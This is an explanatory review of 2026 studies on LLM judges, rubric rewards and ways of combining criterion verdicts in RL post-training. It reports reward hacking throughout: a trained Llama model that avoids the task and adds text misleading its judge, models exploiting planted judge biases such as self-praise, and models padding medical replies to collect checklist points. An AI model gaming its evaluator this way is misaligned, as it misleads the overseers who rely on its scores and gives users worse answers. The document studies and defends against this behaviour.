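In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied judges that give each response one score from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 examples scored by a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others learned to reason in writing first by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Each judge then supplied the GRPO reward for three chat models, and gpt-oss-120b scored the chat models' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

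Every model trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while the scores gpt-oss-120b gave them rose at first and then fell. With larger judges, those scores peaked higher and fell later. A KL penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent the reward hacking, although a similar penalty had prevented most of the damage in Flow-GRPO's image experiments.

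Models trained with 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept getting higher scores from gpt-oss-120b. But when Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from one of the models, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, they found it had learned to consistently avoid the task and add text that misled the judge about the request and the quality of the answer. Rewriting the judge's instructions to target this tactic didn't stop the tactic from working.

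The same trick worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. The small Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. So a high score from a stronger judge doesn't prove that a model is better, especially when the training judge learned from that stronger judge and may share its weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues' study used a panel of models from three companies, which is better protected against this problem, but those models could still share weaknesses.

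As in Xie and colleagues' experiment, the judges' agreement with a stronger model on fixed examples was a poor guide to what happened in training:

| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b (Krippendorff's alpha) | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Fell after a peak |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with a rubric | 0.90 | Fell after a peak |
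| Qwen3-8B, reasoning not learned from gpt-oss-120b | 0.86 | Fell after a peak |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 0.89 | Kept rising |

### What happens with a planted bias?

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell which of a judge's biases a model has exploited. Wang and colleagues therefore planted one bias at a time in a test environment called CHERRL. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scores each response against a rubric, and another checks for a single irrelevant feature. The reward is

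$$R = R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The four features were certain words, a particular format, phrases of blessing and self-praise. The bonus is large, since Wang and colleagues count a rubric score above 0.5 as success.

Training Qwen3-4B with each bias on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench led to hacking in six of the eight combinations of bias and task. In those six, the total reward kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell. Hacking didn't appear for blessings in the instruction-following tasks or for format on HealthBench, possibly because the model rarely produced those features by chance.

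Hacking began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. Wang and colleagues compared these starting points with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is the odds that a successful response had the exploited feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. On instruction-following tasks, the ratio was 1.09 for certain words, 0.86 for format and 0.53 for self-praise, and hacking began at steps 116, 301 and 478 respectively. Features more strongly associated with success were exploited sooner, though six runs are too few to establish a rule. If the pattern holds, models should learn to pad their answers early in training, because longer answers also tend to meet more criteria.

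Hacking reduced how much the models learned. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When the model exploited a planted bias, the score ended between 36.1 and 44.4. On an instruction-following benchmark, the score rose from 31.7 to 33.3 without a bias and fell to between 23.7 and 27.3 with one.

CHERRL shows that a rubric offers little protection when the judge's assessment of something unlisted affects the reward. It doesn't show that checklists are especially easy to game, because the bonus depends on the whole response and would work just as well if added to a single score.

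### Is there a direct comparison?

A fair test would train two copies of one model with the same judge, rewarding one with a single score and the other with a counted checklist, and measure how far each reward drifts from independent human judgement. None of the studies described here does this.

Liu and colleagues come closest with the 14-billion-parameter judge in the table. They gave it a rubric written by gpt-oss-120b for each prompt, and the trained models still showed similar reward hacking. But the judge apparently returned one score, so the experiment tests implicit aggregation rather than counting. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only with counted criteria. Gunjal and colleagues, Viswanathan and colleagues, and Ikezogwo and colleagues used both kinds of reward with the same judge, but they mainly compared the quality of the final models.

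Available results suggest that models can learn to game either kind of reward during long training. A checklist's omissions are easier to find, because anyone can read the criteria and see that nearly all of them reward more content. Finding what influences a single score requires examining what the model has learned to write.

### Leaving out criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to make a rubric harder to exploit by ignoring a new random selection of its criteria at each training step. If a rubric has 30 criteria and the dropout rate is 50%, about 15 count towards the reward. All responses in a GRPO group are scored on the same criteria.

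Let $\delta_{ki}$ be the difference between response $i$'s verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's average verdict, and let $f$ be the dropout rate. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the response's advantage $u_i$ has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_{ki} \qquad\qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_{ki}^2$$

Suppose two responses each lead their group by 5 points. The first meets one criterion worth 10 points, and the second meets ten criteria worth 1 point each. Half the group meets each criterion. If dropout removes each criterion half the time, both responses lead by 2.5 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2.5 for the first and only 0.8 for the second. Dropout makes the reward noisier for a response that relies on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

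They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded responses to new prompts from HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA, using those benchmarks' own rubrics. These are its average scores for steps 400 to 600:

| Model size | Medicine: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
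| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The largest science model fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout.

The gains in medicine are uncertain because nearly every figure comes from one training run. The exception, the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout, scored 26.2 in one run but 23.1 in a repeat, slightly below the result without dropout. Most of the other medical gains are smaller than that difference. The larger gains in science are more convincing.

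Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together, because if "states the probability as 1/2" is dropped alone, a model can still earn points from another version of the same requirement. With 50% dropout, both versions disappear a quarter of the time if they are dropped independently and half the time if they are dropped as a block. Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout. However, the 2.8-point gain, for the 4-billion-parameter medical model, uses the weaker of the two ordinary runs, and averaging both runs of each method reduces it to about 0.9.

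Giving more weight to criteria that separated the responses in a group didn't help. The largest medical model scored 27.0 with this weighting and 28.2 with the unchanged rubric, though the difference could be chance.

Because Claude graded the answers with rubrics, the study mainly measures whether dropout reduces misapplied criteria. It doesn't show whether the models avoided faults the rubrics don't cover.

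### Stopping early and changing the rubric

Stopping at the right time could help more than dropout. The largest science model peaked at 67.5 without dropout, ten points above the late average with dropout. But the peak is hard to recognise because the training judge's score keeps rising after it.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. As the model learns what the rubric requires, the two probabilities move closer together. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score did. But because the signal comes from the rubric, it can't detect problems the rubric omits.

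The obvious remedy for omissions is to add criteria that penalise faults, and results on HealthBench indirectly support this. Criteria about things to avoid make up 22.5% of its weight, compared with 8.6% in the training rubrics. Judges with and without the rubric preferred the same model on 58.5% of HealthBench prompts, compared with 27.8% of the other medical prompts. The prompts also differ in other ways, so penalties may not be the reason for the higher agreement.

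A fixed list of penalties covers only faults that somebody has anticipated. Some methods therefore update the rubric during training, for example by comparing pairs of responses and adding criteria for new faults. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair the rubric before training starts. Mahmoud and colleagues recommend testing penalties and updated rubrics, but their experiments include neither.

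A broad criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" can cover unexpected errors. Viswanathan and colleagues' catch-all requirement similarly discouraged models from giving overviews instead of answers. But criteria that required the judge to verify correctness had only 3.6% of the weight in the medical training rubrics, so a model could fail them all and still score above 0.95.

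## Does it matter how the verdicts are combined?

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has ten equally weighted criteria, and a reply meets all of them except the vital one, recommending an ambulance. The same verdicts from the judge can give this reply three different scores, depending on how they are combined. A weighted sum gives it 0.9. If the ambulance criterion belongs to a group of four that earns points only when all four are met, the reply loses the whole group and scores 0.6. If a reply must meet all ten criteria to earn anything, it scores zero.

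Under a weighted sum, a model can compensate for missing a hard, important criterion by meeting easy, minor ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests how much harm this does in training by keeping the criteria the same and changing how they are combined into a reward.

### One checklist, several rewards

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions whose rubrics had about 30 criteria each. A small model, Doubao-mini, judged the answers during training. A stronger one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then graded the trained models on two measures from HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on more general criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training. One of these is whether an emergency referral is clear or gets lost in a long text.

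Training on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The average reply grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message. Mahmoud and colleagues had found a similar reversal and attributed it to gaps in the rubrics, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum.

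Each trained model's scores in the table are averages over three training runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
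| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric, everything in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

ProRubric is the method that the paper proposes. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. If $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $q_i$ is 1 when the reply complies with criterion $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

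$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|$$

The language model also rewrites each group as a short paragraph and adds a *failure clause*, a condition such as delaying urgent care. A reply that meets this condition gets no credit for the group, however good the rest of the reply is.

For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria worth 233 points were sorted into four groups: recognising an emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), tests to expect (36) and clear communication (20). When the points are simply summed, a reply that fails one 10-point criterion loses 4% of the reward. With groups, failing one criterion fails the whole group, so a reply that fails a 10-point criterion in the emergency group loses 25%. It loses just as much for failing a less important criterion in that group. For example,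 a reply that sends the patient straight to hospital still fails the emergency group if it doesn't tell them to avoid eating and drinking.

In practice, the judge reads the description of a group of criteria and returns one verdict on it, rather than multiplying separate verdicts. It did the same when the groups contained the original criteria word for word. So in every reward that helped, the judge considered several criteria together. Partial credit, where the judge graded each group from 0 to 3, worked about as well as all-or-nothing verdicts. This suggests that judging criteria together matters more than the all-or-nothing rule.

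### What the edits before training showed

The researchers also looked for the problem before training. They edited the starting model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how much each edit changed the reward, which has a maximum of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups, original wording | One overall score | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
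| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

With the weighted sum, just naming an item raised the score by 7.3 points, while removing the key recommendation lowered it by less than a point. A model could therefore score higher by dropping the key recommendation and naming another item on the list. The other three rewards gave little or nothing for naming an item.

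However, they hardly protected the key recommendation either. With the original criteria grouped, removing the recommendation lowered the score no more than it did under the sum, which is surprising given the chest-pain example. This is probably because the starting model's answers already failed most of the groups, so their scores could not fall much further.

By the same arithmetic, grouping can give a weak model less incentive to meet a criterion than a weighted sum does. In the chest-pain example, meeting the ambulance criterion adds 0.1 to a weighted sum. With grouping, it adds 0.4 if the reply meets the other three criteria in the group, and nothing otherwise. If the model meets each of those three half the time, independently, the expected gain is $0.4 \times 0.5^3 = 0.05$, half the gain from the weighted sum. Grouping gives the larger incentive only when the model meets each of the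 other three more than about 63% of the time.

### Is the weighted sum really to blame?

Reweighting the criteria didn't help. Appropriateness stayed at 25.3 even after the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, zeroed the weight of formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalized needless tests.

They also conclude that length isn't the cause, because halving the response limit shortened replies by 42% and barely changed appropriateness. But those replies still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice as long as the starting model's. A strong KL penalty for moving away from the starting model brought the sum-trained model's replies down to 4,100 characters. Its appropriateness was then 49.3, but its coverage was only 28.4, so it had learned little. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because the model trained on one overall score averaged 10,700 characters and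 still did much better than the sum-trained one.

Combining the two remedies looks more useful than using either alone. With ProRubric and a moderate KL penalty, the model scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, in replies of 4,900 characters.

Adding a criterion to every rubric for whether the response answers the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking also helped. With this criterion, the weighted sum's appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as it rose from grouping. ProRubric rose to 43.1 and the single overall score to 44.1. The researchers don't count this as part of their method because the new criterion nearly duplicates the physicians' criteria. That is a fair reason to leave it out of the main comparison, but the result also supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that the rubrics leave out something important. Incomplete rubrics and the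 way verdicts are combined can both be problems, and the gains from fixing them roughly add up.

None of the rewards brought appropriateness back to its starting level of 54.1 while the model still learned much. ProRubric with the strongest penalty came close, at 53.6, but its coverage was only 28.4. Ordinary fine-tuning on existing responses, each the best of six by rubric score, raised appropriateness to 66.3. The fine-tuned model about matched ProRubric on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria (35.1 against 34.7), but it lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, where ProRubric lost almost nothing. Using a rubric to choose good answers for fine-tuning therefore seems much safer than training a model for hundreds of steps to raise its rubric score, although some of the benefit may come from whoever wrote those answers.

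### How far can the judges be trusted?

Models did all the grading. On a set of responses that physicians had also graded, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the physicians nearly as well as they agreed with one another (a balanced F1 of 0.62 against 0.65), but it did worse on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). DeepSeek-V4-Pro had also written ProRubric's groups, but appropriateness changed by less than two points when another model wrote them.

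The size of the measured loss depends heavily on the judge. Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training judge, gave the starting model 78.0 for appropriateness, the sum-trained model 69.8 and the model trained on one overall score 77.8, so training on the overall score appeared to do almost no damage. A judge so similar to the training judge probably misses some of the same faults, which makes the harsher figures more credible, though not certain.

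In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the starting model to the sum-trained one in 65.7% of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna did in 93.6%. They disagreed about ProRubric, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro choosing the starting model over it in 33.1% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 80.2%.

The main pattern also appeared with Qwen3-8B. Its appropriateness score was 62.5 before training, 29.5 after training on the sum, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with one overall score. These models are small, and the study covers only single replies, whereas a good doctor would often ask a question first.

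### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

The researchers trained separate models for four domains and graded their responses on four general criteria, such as whether a response answers the main request first and leaves out unhelpful material. As before, the first two columns of figures come from edits to the starting model's answers.

| Domain | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding real content | Change in appropriateness: weighted sum | Change in appropriateness: ProRubric |
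|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Medicine had the largest loss, and its answers gained the most points from empty mentions. A science criterion might require a derivation of a particle's threshold energy, so mentioning the subject isn't enough. Even so, correct but unrequested material earned points in every domain. This may explain why the science model also became less focused, but it doesn't explain why writing improved. The science rubrics were also much shorter, averaging 7.5 criteria, so the effect of the subject is hard to separate from that of rubric length.

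In dialogue, grouping the original criteria or giving one overall score worked about as well as ProRubric. In science, neither recovered more than 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5 on average, so rewriting the criteria also mattered there.

It is debatable whether the science model really got worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it over the starting model in 262 of 300 blind comparisons. GPT-5.6-luna picked it in only 15, picked the starting model in 151 and had no clear preference in the other 134. The longer answers were more complete but also more repetitive, and the judges weighed those qualities differently.

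### Reading a list without counting it

In the most informative comparison, the overall score beat the weighted sum when both used the same criteria, training judge and data. In medicine, it won by 10.7 points on appropriateness and by 2.8 points on coverage, even though coverage is itself a count of criteria. Gunjal and colleagues had found a smaller advantage for the same kind of reward.

The edits suggest this is because a judge that reads the whole list can decline to reward an empty mention and can mark down a response for a dangerous test that no criterion forbids. It can do neither when it has to give a separate verdict on every item and a formula adds them up.

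This result doesn't support giving an overall grade without a rubric, because every reward in the study used the rubric. It also doesn't settle the question for health advice. Motwani and colleagues got better results from scoring criteria separately than from giving one score for the whole rubric, but they also introduced the criteria gradually and used 13 general ones instead of 30 specific ones. A long list of narrow criteria may give a model more points that are easy to earn.

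### The cost of all-or-nothing scoring

With all its checks in a single group, ProRubric matched the full method on appropriateness but had lower coverage. In 63–66% of this version's GRPO groups, every response got the same reward, so about two thirds of the judging produced no training signal. Requiring every check to pass also makes a single wrong verdict far more damaging, as the arithmetic of averaging showed.

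Using fewer, larger groups also discourages broad answers. On ResearchQA, where a good answer covers many findings, ProRubric scored 61.1, below the weighted sum's 62.9. Across seven benchmarks, however, ProRubric's average was higher by 1.3 points with the smaller model and by about 1.8 with the larger one.

### Gating on essential criteria

A more selective rule is to make only the essential criteria decisive. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, label each criterion "essential" or "additional" and multiply the weighted sum by a *gate* $m$:

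$$r = m \sum_k w_k s_k$$

The score $s_k$ runs from 0 to 1. The gate is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if two or more of them get only partial credit. Otherwise it is 1. A separate gate removes the reward from replies with faults such as endless repetition. If the ambulance criterion is essential, a reply that omits it now gets no reward, while a reply with a minor omission still loses only the points for that criterion.

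The gate can be stricter than it looks, because Yu and colleagues first stretch each criterion's scores within a GRPO group. Some scores, such as those for copying text from an image, are nearly all above 0.9 and would otherwise hardly separate the responses. If every response passes a criterion but the scores differ, the best becomes 1 and the worst 0.5. Taken literally, the formulas then give zero to any response that scores slightly below the group's best on two essential criteria. For example, a response with 0.97 on both would get zero if another had 0.98 on both.

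They trained a 30-billion-parameter vision-language model on three collections of questions. Compared with training that checked only the final answer, their method raised the average score over 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. It's unclear how much the gate contributed to these gains, because the system also checks many criteria with programs and hides the image from the judge so that the judge can't work out the answer itself.

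Other developers apply a gate to faults. In Tian, Li and colleagues' *V-Rubrics* (2026), which also covers questions about images, a confirmed violation of a listed "pitfall" cancels the credit for both the answer and the rubric. In *RUBAS* (2026), on the safety of AI agents, breaking a non-negotiable rule penalizes only that rule's dimension, and the reward is still a weighted average across dimensions.

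### Criteria that depend on other criteria

Sometimes a criterion deserves credit only if another one holds. A reply shouldn't earn points for supporting its diagnosis with evidence if the diagnosis is wrong. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *false credit propagation* for points or penalties that count even though the condition behind them is missing. Davidsonian Scene Graph dealt with the same problem in questions such as whether a dog is wet when there is no dog, and solved it by automatically failing the dependent question.

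Lv and colleagues use a softer rule in their method, GEAR. Before training, a language model draws a graph of which criteria depend on which. Let $p_i$ be the judge's estimate that criterion $i$ holds. The adjusted estimate is

$$\hat{q}_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big(\hat{q}_j + (1 - \hat{q}_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

where the product covers the criteria $j$ on which $i$ depends, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that survives if $j$ fails. It is 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion doesn't apply at all without the other. The reward is then the weighted sum of the adjusted estimates, divided by the total positive weight.

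Suppose the judge is 90% sure that a reply supports its diagnosis with evidence but only 10% sure that the diagnosis is right. With a strong dependency, the adjusted estimate is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25. A plain sum would use 0.9, and a hard gate would use zero.

The table shows average scores on benchmarks for health, writing and law, over three training runs.

| Starting model | Weighted sum | Hard gate | GEAR |
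|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The hard gate did worse than the plain sum for both models. If the judge wrongly fails the first criterion in a chain, a hard gate also removes all the credit that depends on it, while the soft rule keeps some. Hard rules therefore need accurate verdicts on the criteria that others depend on.

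GEAR's gain of six to seven points is large, but other differences in the training setup can change scores just as much. A second baseline, which follows Gunjal and colleagues' explicit aggregation, averaged 59.6 with the Qwen model, nearly seven points below the first baseline, which is also a weighted sum. Adding GEAR to the second baseline raised its average to 65.1, still below the first. The experiment also did not test a single overall score, which would show whether a judge can allow for such dependencies without a graph.

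### Weights that depend on the verdicts

Criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence on the total if the judge gives graded scores. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores each criterion by how much more likely the judge is to answer "yes" than "no", on a logarithmic scale. If the judge typically gives +10 or −10 on one criterion and +2 or −2 on another, the first has five times as much influence.

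Rescaling the criteria so that they all count equally made the rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups of responses ranked in exactly the right order on one dataset fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though the researchers used the true labels for the rescaling. One reason is that when the judge's scores on a criterion are uncertain, stretching them also magnifies their errors. Converting the scores to yes-or-no verdicts was far worse, at 31.4%, partly because it creates many ties. Fan and colleagues got the best results by limiting how far any one criterion can separate two responses. Since they define the right order by the number of criteria each response truly meets, their test can't show whether that number is a good measure of quality.

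The school-test approach of Yazdani and colleagues, known as item response theory, gives the verdicts a different kind of weight. A small network reads the prompt and each criterion $j$, estimates the criterion's difficulty $b_j$ and its *discrimination* $a_j$ (how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones), and updates these estimates during training. The probability that a response of quality $z$ meets the criterion is

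$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $g_j$ is 1 for a criterion that the response met and 0 for one that it failed, the reward is the most probable quality given all the verdicts:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_z \left[\sum_j \log\Big(P_j(z)^{g_j}\big(1 - P_j(z)\big)^{1-g_j}\Big) - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

The last term reflects the assumption that quality follows a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose the variance is 1 and there are two criteria, each with a discrimination of 1, with difficulties of 0 and 2. A response that meets only the easier criterion gets a reward of 0.43, and one that meets only the harder criterion gets 0.62, whereas a count would treat them as equal.

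This makes better use of the verdicts, but it doesn't account for how much each criterion matters. "Tells the user to call an ambulance" may well be an easy criterion to meet. If so, a reply that fails it but meets a harder, trivial criterion could score higher than a reply that meets it but fails the trivial one. The method assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, which is least plausible when one omission can be fatal.

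With Qwen3.5-4B, the method raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 points over a weighted sum, and by 2.8 to 5.6 points on hard criteria. With two other models, the average changed by −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each condition had only one training run, and the main test was again the share of criteria met. The clearest benefit is faster training. When the judge checked only the half of the criteria that would reveal most about the current responses, each training step took 24–29% less time, and the model did about as well as one trained on a weighted sum of all the criteria.

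Tian and colleagues also let the weights depend on the group, by standardising the verdicts on each criterion separately before adding them up. If only one of eight responses meets a criterion, that response gets +2.65 for it, but if four do, each gets only +1. Success on a rarely met criterion therefore counts for more, whether or not the criterion is important.

### Credit for content that isn't there

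No rule for combining verdicts can fully make up for verdicts that are wrong. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete the content the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the deleted text was irrelevant to the criterion, they gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. Some traces of the required content may have survived the editing, but the small differences suggest that the content often had little effect on the judges' verdicts. A weak training judge may therefore explain some of the reward for empty mentions in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which used the same small judge for every reward.

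MetaRubric has the judge give each criterion three scores, for whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so a criterion scored 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 earns 0.1. Two further adjustments lower the total if the response as a whole makes unsupported claims or is padded or off-topic. The reward also includes a quiz in which a small model answers factual questions using only the response.

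The rubric changes during training too. Criteria fall into groups by severity and type, and each group's weight depends on how often the model fails it:

$$w_k = \omega_h e^{\tau_g}, \qquad \tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g + \eta\,(L_g - \bar{L})$$

Here $\omega_h$ is the base weight for severity class $h$, $L_g$ is the failure rate for group $g$, $\bar{L}$ is the average failure rate and $\eta$ sets the speed of change. Limits on $\tau_g$ keep the classes in order, so one "nice-to-have" can't outweigh a "must-have" of the same type. But MetaRubric still adds up credit across criteria, so several nice-to-haves together can outweigh a must-have.

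On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with fixed answers, MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points with three starting models. Its lead was much smaller over Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, at 1.8, 0.4 and 1.2 points. Each result comes from a single run. Removing the checks for content and support lowered MetaRubric's score by 1.2 points on HealthBench-Hard and 2.6 on a dental X-ray benchmark.

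The revised rubric was of little use by itself. When Fan and Yoon trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the final version from the start, it scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 13.0 for the full method and 10.6 for ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric. They suggest that revisions to the rubric help because they match the errors the model is making at the time.
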